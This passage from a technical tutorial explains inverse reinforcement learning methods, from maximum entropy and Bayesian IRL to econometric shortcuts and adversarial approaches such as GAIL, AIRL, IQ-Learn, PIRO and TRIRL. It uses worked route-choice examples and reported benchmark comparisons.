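where f(τ) lists the trajectory's feature totals and Z is the sum of exp(w · f) over all possible trajectories. Each extra point of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by e, or about 2.7.

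The exponential comes from the principle of maximum entropy. The entropy of a distribution, −Σ P ln P, measures how evenly it spreads its probability. Many distributions over trajectories can have the same average feature totals as the demonstrator, μ_E. The principle is to choose the one with the highest entropy, because any other would contain a pattern that the recordings don't support.

1. Maximise −Σ P(τ) ln P(τ), subject to Σ P(τ) f(τ) = μ_E and Σ P(τ) = 1.

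2. Give each condition a Lagrange multiplier: a list of weights w for the feature totals, and a number ν for the sum of the probabilities. Setting the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero gives −ln P(τ) − 1 + w · f(τ) + ν = 0.

3. Rearrange this to P(τ) = exp(w · f(τ)) × exp(ν − 1). The last factor is the same for every trajectory, so it must be 1/Z.

The reward weights therefore appear as the multipliers that make the feature totals match.

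The driver's average totals are (0.66, 0.66), and only one mix of the three routes has those totals. If we add a fourth route, D, at (0.5, 0.5), other mixes have them too. For example, a driver who takes C on 80% of mornings and D on the other 20% has the same totals as the driver who splits the 20% between A and B. The maximum entropy mix is 80% C and about 6.7% each of A, B and D.

### Fitting the weights

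The observer finds the weights by making the recorded trajectories as probable as possible. The average log-probability of the recordings is w · μ_E − ln Z, and the derivative of ln Z is the average feature totals under the current weights. The gradient is therefore

μ_E − Σ P(τ) f(τ),

or observed features minus expected features. If the driver's recorded trips are faster on average than the trips the current weights predict, the weight on speed goes up. The objective has no false peaks, so it doesn't matter where the search starts.

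In the three-route example, the driver's totals for speed and safety are equal, so the two weights have the same value, w. C then scores 1.4w and A scores w, so C is exp(0.4w) times as probable as A. In the recordings this ratio is 8, so w = ln 8 / 0.4, or about 5.2.

| Weight on each feature | Probability of C | Expected total for each feature | Observed minus expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.567 | 0.093 |
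| 1 | 43% | 0.585 | 0.075 |
| 5.2 | 80% | 0.660 | 0 |
| 8 | 92% | 0.685 | −0.025 |

The size of the weights is now meaningful, unlike in the margin methods. The weights would be about 11.5 for a driver who took C on 98% of mornings and A and B on 1% each. Large weights can mean strong preferences or careful choosing, and the recordings cannot show which. If a driver always took C, the weights would grow without limit, so a faultless record requires a penalty on large weights.

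Mistakes also reveal preferences that can't be inferred from perfect behaviour. The earlier methods could not distinguish a driver who cares more about speed from one who cares more about safety if both always took C. If a driver takes C on 80% of mornings, A on 15% and B on 5%, the fitted weights are 6.1 for speed and 5.0 for safety. This inference assumes that mistakes are more common when they lose less reward. If the driver takes A out of habit, the extra weight on speed is spurious.

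Once the learner has inferred the weights, it can do better than the driver by taking route C, the best route under the learned reward, every morning instead of repeating the driver's mistakes.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to more than 100,000 miles of GPS recordings from Yellow Cab taxis in Pittsburgh, using features such as road type and number of lanes. They used the fitted model to recommend routes that included some of the cab drivers' tricks for avoiding traffic. Rawat and Rust report that the model was nearly 80% accurate on held-out trips.

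### The two steps remain

With three routes, one line of arithmetic gives the expected features. A longer task has too many trajectories to list, so the observer has to compute a policy for the current reward and then calculate the features that policy is expected to collect. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the cycle.

1. Policy step: compute "soft" values for the current reward from

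 Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) and V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a),

 where the second sum runs over the actions. Then choose each action with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

2. Run this policy forward from the starting states and add up the features it collects.

3. Reward step: move the weights a little in the direction of observed minus expected features, and go back to the first step.

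The equations are the same as in ordinary planning, except that the logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum over actions, so actions nearly as good as the best one also add to a state's value. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called softmax.

In the corridor, with γ at 0.5 and a reward of 1 in square 3 only, the soft policy goes right with probability 0.54 in square 1, 0.67 in square 2 and 0.63 in square 3. Turning back once from those squares and then acting optimally would lose 0.25, 0.75 and 0.5 in discounted reward, so the soft policy makes mistakes most often where they lose the least reward. With a reward of 10 in square 3, the probabilities of going right rise to 0.92, 0.999 and 0.993.

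Each weight update requires a new policy, so the method needs as much reinforcement learning as the earlier loops, or more if the steps are small. But it extends easily to rewards that aren't weighted sums, including neural networks, by following the gradient of the likelihood. Gleave and Toyer note that the justification from matching features no longer applies in that case, but that the method still seems to work well in practice.

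### When outcomes depend on luck

The formula P(τ) = exp(w · f(τ))/Z treats the demonstrator as choosing a whole trajectory, but when the dynamics are random, the demonstrator can choose only actions. Gleave and Toyer illustrate the difference with a path that always reaches the goal and a shortcut that reaches it half the time and otherwise ends badly.

Suppose a sure path has a reward of 1, and a shortcut has an even chance of a reward of 3 or −100. The obvious way to extend the formula is to multiply exp(reward) by the probability of each outcome. The sure path then gets a weight of e, about 2.7, the lucky shortcut gets e³/2, about 10, and the unlucky shortcut gets almost nothing. This gives the lucky shortcut a probability of 79%, although even a driver who always took the shortcut would be lucky only half the time. An observer who fitted this model to a careful driver, who never takes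 the shortcut, would have to lower the reward of the lucky outcome to explain its absence from the recordings.

The mistake comes from maximising the entropy of whole trajectories. Part of that entropy comes from the demonstrator's choices and part from the dynamics, so maximising the total favours actions with uncertain results. Ziebart and others corrected this in 2010 with maximum causal entropy, which counts only the randomness of each action given what the demonstrator knew at the time. The soft equations above are the causal version. They average over the possible next states before taking the exponential, so the shortcut has a Q of −48.5, compared with 1 for the sure path, and a probability of practically zero. When the dynamics are deterministic, the two versions agree.

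### Keeping every plausible reward

A maximum entropy fit returns one set of weights, whether it is based on ten trips or ten thousand. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, instead returns a probability distribution over reward functions. The observer starts with a prior distribution and multiplies each reward function's prior probability by the probability of the recorded actions under that reward function. The observer then divides by the total to get the posterior distribution.

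Under Boltzmann rationality, a demonstrator chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where Q* is the ordinary value of taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards. A β of zero means random behaviour, and a very large β means almost perfect behaviour. Observers usually assume they know β. Since doubling β has the same effect on the likelihood as doubling the reward, recordings of one demonstrator can't reveal both β and the scale of the reward.

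Suppose the observer of the three routes sets β to 1 and initially considers three rewards equally likely, with weights of 2, 5 or 8 on both features. After ten trips with the 8–1–1 split, their posterior probabilities are about 12%, 60% and 27%. After a hundred trips in the same proportions, the probability of the middle reward exceeds 99.9%. The weights are still quite uncertain after ten trips, but this doesn't affect a learner choosing among these routes, because all three rewards rank C first. The distribution is worth computing when plausible rewards favour different actions.

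Bayesian and maximum entropy methods can also give different answers because Bayesian methods use ordinary values and maximum entropy methods use soft ones. Suppose a driver can turn left onto a single road or right towards a fork with two roads, and all three roads are equally good. With ordinary values, the two turns are equally good, so the road on the left gets a probability of 1/2 and the others get 1/4 each. With soft values, each road gets 1/3. Rawat and Rust call the first pattern label bias and count it against the Bayesian version. But soft values have an odd effect if the two roads on the right are really two lanes of one road, because listing the lanes separately raises the probability of turning right from 1/2 to 2/3.

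Ramachandran and Amir also connected their method with the earlier programs. Rawat and Rust explain that Ng and Russell's rule picks the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which corresponds to the rule's L1 penalty.

The main obstacle to Bayesian methods has been cost. Ramachandran and Amir drew samples from the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random search that spends more time on more probable rewards, and solved an MDP for one candidate after another. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work in the other direction. Their method, QVIRL, trains a neural network to produce a distribution over Q-values, then obtains the rewards from

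R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′).

Going from Q-values to rewards takes one step and no planning.

QVIRL was tested on 100 random grids of 64 squares, each with five demonstrations of five steps. These grids are small enough for a slow sampling method to provide a reference. The true reward fell inside QVIRL's 90% intervals 90% of the time, compared with 89% for the sampler and 52% for AVRIL, an earlier fast method. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one 100, QVIRL's learned policies scored 71, the sampler's 75 and AVRIL's −22.

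QVIRL is also the first Bayesian method to learn from raw video-game images, but the extra information did not improve its scores in the games. It averaged 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, while IQ-Learn, which estimates a single set of soft Q-values, averaged 20.0 and 740. However, QVIRL gave much higher probability than IQ-Learn to the expert's moves in recordings it had not seen.

Using uncertainty about the reward to act cautiously also helped little. In the grids, a policy designed to do well under the worst 10% of plausible rewards raised the average score in those cases only from 49.0 to 49.7, and lowered the average over all plausible rewards from 106.4 to 89.6. The uncertainty was more useful for choosing demonstrations. In a simulated lunar lander, asking the expert to start from the most informative states clearly beat choosing starting states at random. Bajgar and colleagues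 point out in their 2025 paper on active learning that dangerous situations may be rare in ordinary recordings. A learner that tracks its uncertainty can request demonstrations of them.

In the grids and the video games, the demonstrators were programs that made Boltzmann-rational mistakes, the kind QVIRL assumes. The intervals would be less reliable for a person whose mistakes follow another pattern.

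### The same rule in economics

Economists reached the softmax rule by assuming that people don't make mistakes. In a dynamic discrete choice model, the person's reward for action a is R(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) represents a circumstance that the person can see and the observer can't. The driver might take route A one morning because there is a parcel to drop off on the way. The person always chooses the best action, but the choice looks random to the observer. John Rust used such a model in 1987 to study when Harold Zurcher, who maintained a fleet of buses, replaced their engines.

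If the private terms are independent and follow an extreme value distribution, the probability of each action is the softmax of its Q-value, and the values satisfy the same soft equations. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* that Rust's estimation method, the nested fixed point algorithm, is equivalent to maximum causal entropy when the reward is a weighted sum of features. The two methods also have the same gradient. Rawat and Rust find the economists' explanation more natural, because it isn't clear why anyone would want their own behaviour to be random.

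The reason the driver sometimes took A or B matters when someone acts on the learned reward. With weights of 5.2, C scores 7.28 and the other two routes score 5.20. If the trips on A and B were slips, the driver averages 6.86, and a learner that always takes C gains 0.42. If the driver had good private reasons for those trips, those reasons add to the rewards and raise the driver's true average to 7.50, so always taking C loses 0.22. The recordings are identical in both cases, so the observer needs another way to find out why the driver strayed.

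Economists also found ways to fit the weights without solving the MDP after every update. They use the fact that, under softmax, the log of the ratio of two actions' probabilities equals the difference between their Q-values, which is ln 8 in the route example. Hotz and Miller's 1993 method does this in three steps.

1. Estimate the demonstrator's policy by counting how often each action occurs in each state.

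2. Compute how much of each feature this policy goes on to collect after every action, and how much randomness its later choices contain. These are linear equations, which need solving only once.

3. Choose the weights so that the softmax of the resulting Q-values fits the recorded actions. Each update now takes only matrix multiplication.

Aguirregabiria and Mira's 2002 version then replaces the policy estimated from counts with the fitted one and repeats the second and third steps, usually fewer than ten times. It converges to the same answer as the full method if the first estimate is close enough. Sanghvi and colleagues compared the training times.

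| Task | Maximum causal entropy | Repeated shortcut | Single-pass shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, 10,000 states | 4,196 s | 589 s | 194 s |
| Grid of 64 by 64 squares with coloured objects | 10,699 s | 341 s | 104 s |

The shortcuts need enough recordings for the counts to be reliable. In a grid with just three features (path, obstacle and goal), maximum causal entropy needed only a few trajectories, because avoiding one obstacle gives evidence about all of them, while the shortcuts did badly until they had more data. In the mountain-car task, where Sanghvi and colleagues gave every state its own feature, all the methods needed about 400 trajectories, and the methods that took less computation were the better choice. Rawat and Rust mention a newer estimator, published in 2026 by Oğuz and Bray, with reported speed-ups of up to a thousandfold.

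### When the demonstrators are wrong in the same way

Softmax methods assume that the best choice is also the most common one. Suppose the driver has barely heard of route C, and takes A on 80% of mornings and B and C on 10% each. Maximum entropy fits these figures with a weight of −1.6 on speed and −3.6 on safety. The driver appears to dislike both speed and safety, but actually just doesn't know about a better route. With more recordings of the same driver, the method would estimate the same wrong weights more precisely.

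*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) replaces the noise model with a limit on how bad each demonstrator can be. For each demonstrator k, the observer specifies a number εₖ and keeps every reward function under which that demonstrator's total reward is within εₖ of the best possible. The inferred reward function must lie in the overlap of these sets. Each condition is linear, so a linear program can search the overlap.

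Two drivers who never take route C can together show that it is best. Suppose the weights on speed and safety are non-negative and add up to 1, so that A scores the weight on speed, B scores the weight on safety and C scores 0.7. The first driver always takes A, the second always takes B, and the observer knows that each driver's route scores within 0.25 of the best. Both A and B must then score at least 0.45, so the weight on speed is between 0.45 and 0.55, and C is the best route throughout that range. Given the same recordings, maximum entropy with unconstrained weights would drive both weights towards minus infinity because nobody takes C.

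The result depends on the declared limits. With a limit of 0.1, the first driver's behaviour requires a weight on speed of at least 0.6 and the second's requires at most 0.4, so no reward fits both. With a limit of 0.5, the rewards that fit both also include some that make A or B best. The paper's guarantees assume that the limits are loose enough to keep every reward the observer wants to recover. Under that assumption, adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of remaining rewards. The remaining error is small if some mix of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour. It can also be small when none of them does, as long as their different strengths together rule out the wrong rewards.

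In the first experiment, the demonstrators had to cross a 20 by 20 grid with 20 hidden portals. When each demonstrator knew only one portal, adding demonstrators up to a total of 20 reduced the optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. The second experiment trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to judge sequences of calls to five arithmetic tools, with five demonstrators who could each use only one tool properly. The learned scores were higher for the correct sequence than for a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy and 50% for a constant score.

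These tests suit the method because each demonstrator was expert at something and their areas of expertise complemented one another. Declaring the limits is harder in practice. The paper suggests starting with generous limits and tightening them while monitoring performance on separate data and checking whether the constraints still hold. If this tuning excludes the true reward, the guarantee no longer applies.

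### Choosing between the methods

The choice depends mainly on what the observer knows about the mistakes.

- If the demonstrator is close to faultless and the aim is a good policy, a margin method or feature matching is enough. Maximum margin planning also works with fast path planners, which soft values rule out.

- If the demonstrator slips now and then, and more often when little is at stake, maximum causal entropy is the natural default. With a finite table of states and plenty of recordings, the economists' shortcuts give much the same answer far sooner.

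- If recordings are scarce, or the observer can ask for more, a Bayesian method is worth its extra cost, provided that the plausible rewards lead to different decisions. A quick test is to sample a few rewards and compare their best policies.

- If the demonstrators share a blind spot, neither kind of softmax method will repair it. Limits on each demonstrator's shortfall can help, and so can a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. Some biases in human behaviour need a model of their own.

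Before relying on softmax, the observer should test it on choices that could contradict it. The fourth route, D, provides such a test, whereas two weights are enough to reproduce any split among the other three routes, as long as the driver takes each of them sometimes. If the driver takes C on 80% of mornings, A and B on 10% each and D never, the fitted model still predicts D on 6.7% of mornings. If the driver still hasn't taken D after a hundred mornings, either the driver's mistakes don't follow the softmax rule, or D has a drawback that the features leave out.

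## Reducing the cost of repeated reinforcement learning

The economists' shortcuts avoid planning again after every change of reward, but they need a finite table of states and known dynamics. A robot arm putting plates in a rack has neither, because its joint angles vary continuously and there is no known model of how a plate moves when it touches the rack. One run of reinforcement learning can also take hours. At one hour per run, Abbeel and Ng's 30 rounds would take 30 hours, and the 500 small steps of a maximum entropy fit would take about three weeks.

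A series of methods from 2016 onwards alternate between improving the policy a little and adjusting the reward a little, rather than fully training the policy before each reward update. The whole process therefore takes about as much computation as one long run of reinforcement learning. The drawback is that the reward step compares the demonstrator with a policy that is not yet optimal for the current reward.

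### Updating the reward during policy search

The maximum entropy fit needs Z, the sum of exp(reward) over every possible trajectory. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate Z from the trajectories that the robot tries while it is learning. If the policy produces trajectory τⱼ with probability q(τⱼ), the estimate from M trajectories is

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(R(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ).

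Dividing by q corrects for the policy trying some trajectories more often than others. This technique, called importance sampling, works well only if the policy already tends to choose trajectories with high rewards.

For the driver with three routes and weights of 5.2, Z is about 1,800. If the learner's policy picks route C on only 1% of trips, ten trips will probably include no C, and the estimate of Z will be 366. If they include one C, the estimate will be about 14,800. But if the learner already picks the routes in the driver's proportions, 80% C and 10% each for A and B, every trip gives the correct value of Z. Finn and colleagues therefore alternate between policy search and updating the reward. Each round of policy search produces trajectories better suited to estimating Z, and each better estimate improves the reward.

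The reward is a neural network of roughly 3,000 to 16,000 parameters that takes the robot's raw state as input, so nobody has to design features. Two penalties constrain this flexible reward. One discourages abrupt changes in reward along a trajectory, and the other encourages the reward to rise steadily as a demonstration approaches its goal. A limit on how much the policy can change in one round prevents it from optimizing too far for a bad early reward.

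Finn and colleagues also found that their objective often became unbounded unless they added the demonstrations to the sampled trajectories. In the route example, if the sample contains only A and B, the estimate of ln Z rises by 1 for each unit added to both weights, while the driver's average reward rises by 1.32, so the fit keeps improving as the weights grow without limit. Once C is in the sample, the estimate eventually rises by 1.4 per unit, faster than the reward, and the weights stop growing.

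Finn and colleagues tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, with 25 to 30 human demonstrations for each task. The first task was to place a plate in a dish rack. A reward they wrote by hand had produced a motion so aggressive that it cracked a plate. The learned reward led to success in every trial, while an earlier sampling method never succeeded. The second task was to pour almonds into a cup whose position the robot had to find by camera. When the robot learned the reward and the policy together for each new cup position, it succeeded 84.7% of the time. When they kept the learned reward and trained a new policy on it, the success rate fell to 34%.

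That drop is the method's main drawback. The reward had been fitted only to trajectories produced by one policy as it improved, so it was unreliable elsewhere. Finn and colleagues point out that an observer who only wants the behaviour can keep the policy and discard the reward.

### Turning the reward step into a classifier

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, questioned whether someone who wants a policy needs to learn a reward. Their method, GAIL, uses a classifier and is derived from maximum causal entropy. The derivation uses the discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state, written ρ_π(s, a) for the learner and ρ_E(s, a) for the demonstrator.

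1. A policy's expected reward is Σ ρ_π r. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward that gives the demonstrator the greatest lead over the best competing policy, minus a penalty ψ(r) that limits the reward. The competing policy also gets a bonus H(π) for keeping its choices random.

2. Ho and Ermon show that the order of the two searches can be reversed. The final policy is the one that minimises

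 max over r of [Σ ρ_E r − Σ ρ_π r − ψ(r)] − H(π).

The first part measures how far the learner's visits are from the demonstrator's. If ψ only requires r to be a weighted sum of features with a weight vector of length at most 1, this measure is the distance that Abbeel and Ng minimise between the learner's and demonstrator's feature totals.

3. GAIL allows any positive reward and writes it as r = −ln(1 − D), where D(s, a) is a number between 0 and 1. Its penalty is the demonstrator's total of r − ln D. Subtracting this penalty cancels r in the demonstrator's total and leaves

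 max over D of [Σ ρ_E ln D + Σ ρ_π ln(1 − D)].

This is the standard objective for training a classifier, where D is the probability that a state and action came from the demonstrator. The best classifier has D = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π), and the objective then measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of visits, which is zero only when they match. The reward step is now a few updates to the classifier, and the policy step is one small improvement to the policy under the reward −ln(1 − D). Generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, train a generator against a classifier in the same way.

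Suppose the learner starts by choosing the three routes equally often, while the driver keeps to the 80–10–10 split. The best classifier gives C a D of 0.71 and the other two routes 0.23 each, so C earns a reward of 1.22 and the others 0.26. The learner should therefore take C more often, but not exclusively. If it cut A and B to 0.1% of mornings each, the next classifier would give them rewards of 4.6 and C only 0.59, and a learner that optimised fully would switch back to A and B. GAIL prevents this by using trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much the policy's action probabilities can change in each step.

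When the learner matches the driver exactly, D is 0.5 for every route, so every route receives the same reward, 0.69. A new learner trained on this constant reward would learn nothing. During training, each reward only indicates how to change the current policy, and it is out of date once the policy has changed.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. It almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance, and on a walking humanoid it matched the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried. Behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% on the humanoid, but it needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on Reacher, a simple arm task. GAIL needed about as much practice in the simulator as TRPO needed to train the demonstrator from the true reward. That is a lot of practice for one imitation, but far less than in a classical loop, which requires that much in every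 round.

### A classifier with a reward inside it

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept GAIL's alternation but changed the classifier so that a reward would remain at the end. Their method, AIRL, uses

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)],

where π is the learner's current policy, which the observer knows, and only f is learned. The policy's reward is ln D − ln(1 − D), which simplifies to f − ln π. Maximising it is ordinary maximum entropy reinforcement learning with f as the reward.

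D still ends at 0.5 everywhere, but this now means that exp(f) equals the demonstrator's probability for each action. In the route example, f is ln 0.8 = −0.22 for C and ln 0.1 = −2.30 for A and B. The difference of 2.08 equals the reward difference from the maximum entropy fit.

In tasks with more than one step, f also contains the value of the states that an action leads to. For the soft walker in the corridor, with γ at 0.5 and a reward of 1 in square 3, f for going right is −0.62 in square 1, −0.41 in square 2 and −0.46 in square 3. It is highest in square 2, which has no reward of its own. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into

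f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

so that h can absorb the state values and leave the reward in g. They prove that g recovers the true reward, apart from a constant, if the dynamics are deterministic and satisfy a technical condition, and the true reward depends only on the state. Whether such a reward transfers to new conditions is a separate test.

With 50 demonstrations per task, AIRL imitated about as well as GAIL. It scored 1,239 against GAIL's 1,359 on Ant, a four-legged simulated robot, and 1,840 against 1,643 on Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner. In these runs, g could depend on the action as well as the state. When g depended only on the state, the Half-Cheetah score fell to 892, so the restriction that helps to identify the reward can make imitation worse. Fu and colleagues also tried classifying whole trajectories instead of single steps, but this method overfitted easily and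 failed on all but the simplest task.

### One function for both reward and policy

GAIL and AIRL still train two models against each other. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, removed the contest by learning a single soft Q-function. The softmax of Q is a policy, and the soft equations, rearranged, give the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a).

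Changing Q changes the reward and the policy together, so the policy is always optimal for the reward. The learner's expected reward plus its randomness bonus equals V at the starting state. IQ-Learn can therefore maximise the demonstrator's discounted total of r, minus V at the starting state, minus a penalty on the size of the reward. Garg and colleagues prove that this objective has a single peak when Q can be any function. When Q is a neural network, the guarantee does not apply to the network's weights.

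For the three routes, the objective without its penalty is the log-likelihood of the driver's choices, so IQ-Learn solves the same problem as before, but more directly. Adding it to an existing Q-learning program takes fewer than 15 lines of code, and it can learn from recordings alone, without a simulator. On Atari games, it performed three to seven times better than earlier methods with a third of the practice.

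But the observer doesn't end up with a separate reward. Calculating r from Q requires the average value of the next state, which the observer must either compute with a model of the dynamics or estimate noisily from individual transitions. With continuous actions, the sum inside V has infinitely many terms, so Garg and colleagues train a separate policy to approximate it, which brings back some of the alternation they had removed.

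### Limiting the change in the reward

Two more recent methods limit their updates to regain the steady improvement of the classical loop. The earlier one, from *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025), measures progress by the likelihood of the demonstrator's actions under the policy that is optimal for the current reward. The logarithm of this likelihood equals, up to a constant, the demonstrator's lead over that policy, including the randomness bonus.

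The observer would have to find the optimal policy for a new reward to evaluate that reward exactly. Chen and colleagues instead use a surrogate that keeps the old policy and calculates how much the demonstrator outperforms it under the new reward. The surrogate can overestimate the log-likelihood, because a new policy might do better under the new reward than the old policy does. They prove that the true log-likelihood is at least the surrogate minus Cδ, where δ is the largest change in reward for any state and action, and C is a constant that depends on γ, the number of actions and the size of the rewards. Trust Region Reward Optimization (TRRO) chooses the reward that maximises this lower bound, so the likelihood cannot fall if the policy step is exact.

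The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because an observer who followed the rule exactly would never change the reward. In the corridor, with γ at 0.5 and rewards of at most 1, C is about 210. The discounted visits of the walker and the learner each add up to 2, so changing every reward by at most δ can raise the surrogate by no more than 4δ, while the penalty is about 210δ. The penalty also outweighs the gain for any other γ and any task with a choice of actions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that C is often so large that it makes the updates excessively small.

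Their practical algorithm, Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO), keeps the idea but replaces C with an adjustable number μ. Each round has three parts:

1. Improve the policy for several rounds under the current reward.
2. Take several gradient steps on the reward, increasing the demonstrator's lead minus μ times the change in reward, measured on a sample of states and actions.
3. Raise μ if the reward changed much more than a target amount, and lower it if the reward changed much less.

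PIRO therefore has no formal guarantee, and the evidence for it is experimental. Chen and colleagues gave each method one demonstration per task and averaged the true reward over five runs. ML-IRL, an earlier method, also alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the reward, but it does not limit the change as PIRO does.

| Task | Demonstrator | GAIL | AIRL | IQ-Learn | ML-IRL | PIRO |
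|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 997 | 991 | 3,590 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 508 | 281 | 1,848 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Walker | 5,525 | 4,158 | 73 | 3,023 | 4,795 | 5,644 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,536 | 14 | 3,425 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
| Half-Cheetah | 12,266 | 1,299 | 2,251 | 3,826 | 11,873 | 12,587 |

PIRO came first on every task except Hopper, a one-legged robot, where GAIL and IQ-Learn did better. But ML-IRL was already close, so the limit on the reward accounts for only part of PIRO's lead over the adversarial methods. The limit mattered more on three mazes for a four-legged robot. In the smallest maze, PIRO scored 25.7, compared with 4.2 for ML-IRL and 35.6 for the demonstrator. PIRO's iterations were slower, taking 96 to 178 seconds each compared with 3 to 14 for GAIL, although PIRO may need fewer of them.

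### Correcting the reward to suit the policy

Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, limit the policy step instead. The smaller step won't reach the optimal policy for the new reward, so their method, TRIRL, then finds a different reward for which the resulting policy is optimal. Each round has four steps.

1. Run the current policy and train a classifier to separate its behaviour from the demonstrator's. The classifier's log-odds, ln(D/(1 − D)), estimate ln(ρ_E/ρ_π).

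2. Move the reward part of the way towards a multiple of that estimate: r̃ = (1 − α)r + αβ ln(ρ_E/ρ_π). Here α is the step size, and β sets how much matching the demonstrator matters compared with keeping choices random.

3. Improve the policy on r̃ while keeping it within a set distance of the old policy. This limit is the trust region. The calculation also produces a number η, which is zero if the limit makes no difference and grows as the limit holds the policy back more.

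4. Discard r̃ and take a smaller step from the old reward, α/(1 + η) instead of α.

The new policy is exactly optimal, in the soft sense, for the corrected reward. The limit in the third step acts like an extra reward of η ln π_old for staying close to the old policy. Since the old policy was optimal for the old reward, ln π_old equals the old reward plus a difference in state values that doesn't affect which policy is best. So the limited policy is optimal for a weighted average of r̃ and the old reward, and this average is the smaller step.

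Suppose the learner starts with a reward of zero and chooses each route equally often, with α at 0.2 and β at 10. The provisional reward r̃ puts C ahead of A and B by 4.16, and the optimal soft policy for it would take C on 97% of mornings, compared with the driver's 80%. If the trust region gives an η of 3, the learner takes C on only 59%. The corrected step of 0.05 puts C ahead by 1.04, and the optimal soft policy for that reward also takes C on 59% of mornings. Repeating the cycle brings the learner to 77%, slightly below the driver's 80% because β is finite. The final reward is β times the remaining difference in log-probabilities, so it doesn't disappear as GAIL's does.

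An exact policy step and an exact ln(ρ_E/ρ_π) would guarantee that every round brings the learner closer to the demonstrator. With neural networks, both are approximate, and the best-performing version of TRIRL limits the policy in every state separately, which departs slightly from the theory. The reward is also awkward to store because each round adds another classifier to it, so Diwan and colleagues keep the most recent classifiers and compress the older ones into a single network.

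Diwan and colleagues compared the methods on eight simulated tasks, including walking and running for the Unitree G1 humanoid, with 20 random seeds for each task. On a scale where the demonstrator scores 1, TRIRL's average over the middle half of the runs was 0.79. GAIL scored 0.33, AIRL 0.17 and LSIQ, a successor to IQ-Learn, 0.18. Performance was poor when they gave GAIL the same method for limiting the policy, or removed the correction to the reward from TRIRL, so the correction seems to matter. TRIRL used 7.6 gigabytes of graphics memory on average, compared with 1.1 for GAIL. On Ant, TRIRL took 82 seconds per million steps and GAIL took 51.

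TRIRL's learned reward also worked better than AIRL's when separated from the policy trained alongside it. Diwan and colleagues froze the learned rewards and trained new policies on them from scratch. On Half-Cheetah, TRIRL's score fell from 0.83 to 0.70 and AIRL's from 0.39 to 0.08. On Hopper, however, the version of TRIRL used for this test scored lower than AIRL during the original training (0.49 against 0.68).

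Neither paper compares PIRO with TRIRL, and their figures for older methods differ widely. AIRL reached 68% of the demonstrator's score on Hopper in one paper and less than 1% in the other. Chen and colleagues used one demonstration, whereas Diwan and colleagues used 30 and tuned every method for each task, so a result such as TRIRL scoring 2.4 times as high as GAIL depends partly on the set-up. The rankings are better evidence than the size of the differences. For a new task, a well-tuned GAIL or ML-IRL is still worth running as a baseline.

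### When the classifier is too accurate too early

At the start of training, the learner is clumsy and easy to tell from an expert. If the classifier becomes almost certain, D is close to 0 for everything the learner does. An action with a D of 0.001 then earns a GAIL reward of 0.001, and a better one with a D of 0.002 earns 0.002, so the learner gets almost no guidance. AIRL's formula gives −6.9 and −6.2, a much larger difference. According to *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), GAIL's formula mainly encourages the learner to do more of what it does too rarely, while AIRL's also penalises what it does too often.

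Errors in the other direction are just as harmful. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis explain that an overconfident classifier can give poor behaviour a D near 1, which inflates GAIL's reward. A D of 0.99 gives a reward of 4.6, and a D of 0.9999 gives 9.2. A remedy called CREDO clips these extreme rewards. Other remedies are to train the classifier less often or to freeze it while its accuracy is high. TRIRL is less sensitive to how often the classifier is trained, because it needs an accurate estimate of ln(ρ_E/ρ_π). On Ant, Diwan and colleagues varied the ratio of classifier updates to policy updates from 0.1 to 20. TRIRL performed well throughout, even with a nearly perfect classifier, while GAIL was highly sensitive to the ratio.

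Checking how the classifier distinguishes the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's can also help. If the learner's actions are larger or jerkier, the classifier may use only that difference, regardless of how well the learner performs the task. Putting both sets of actions on the same scale, or removing the input that reveals the difference, then works better than slowing the classifier's training.

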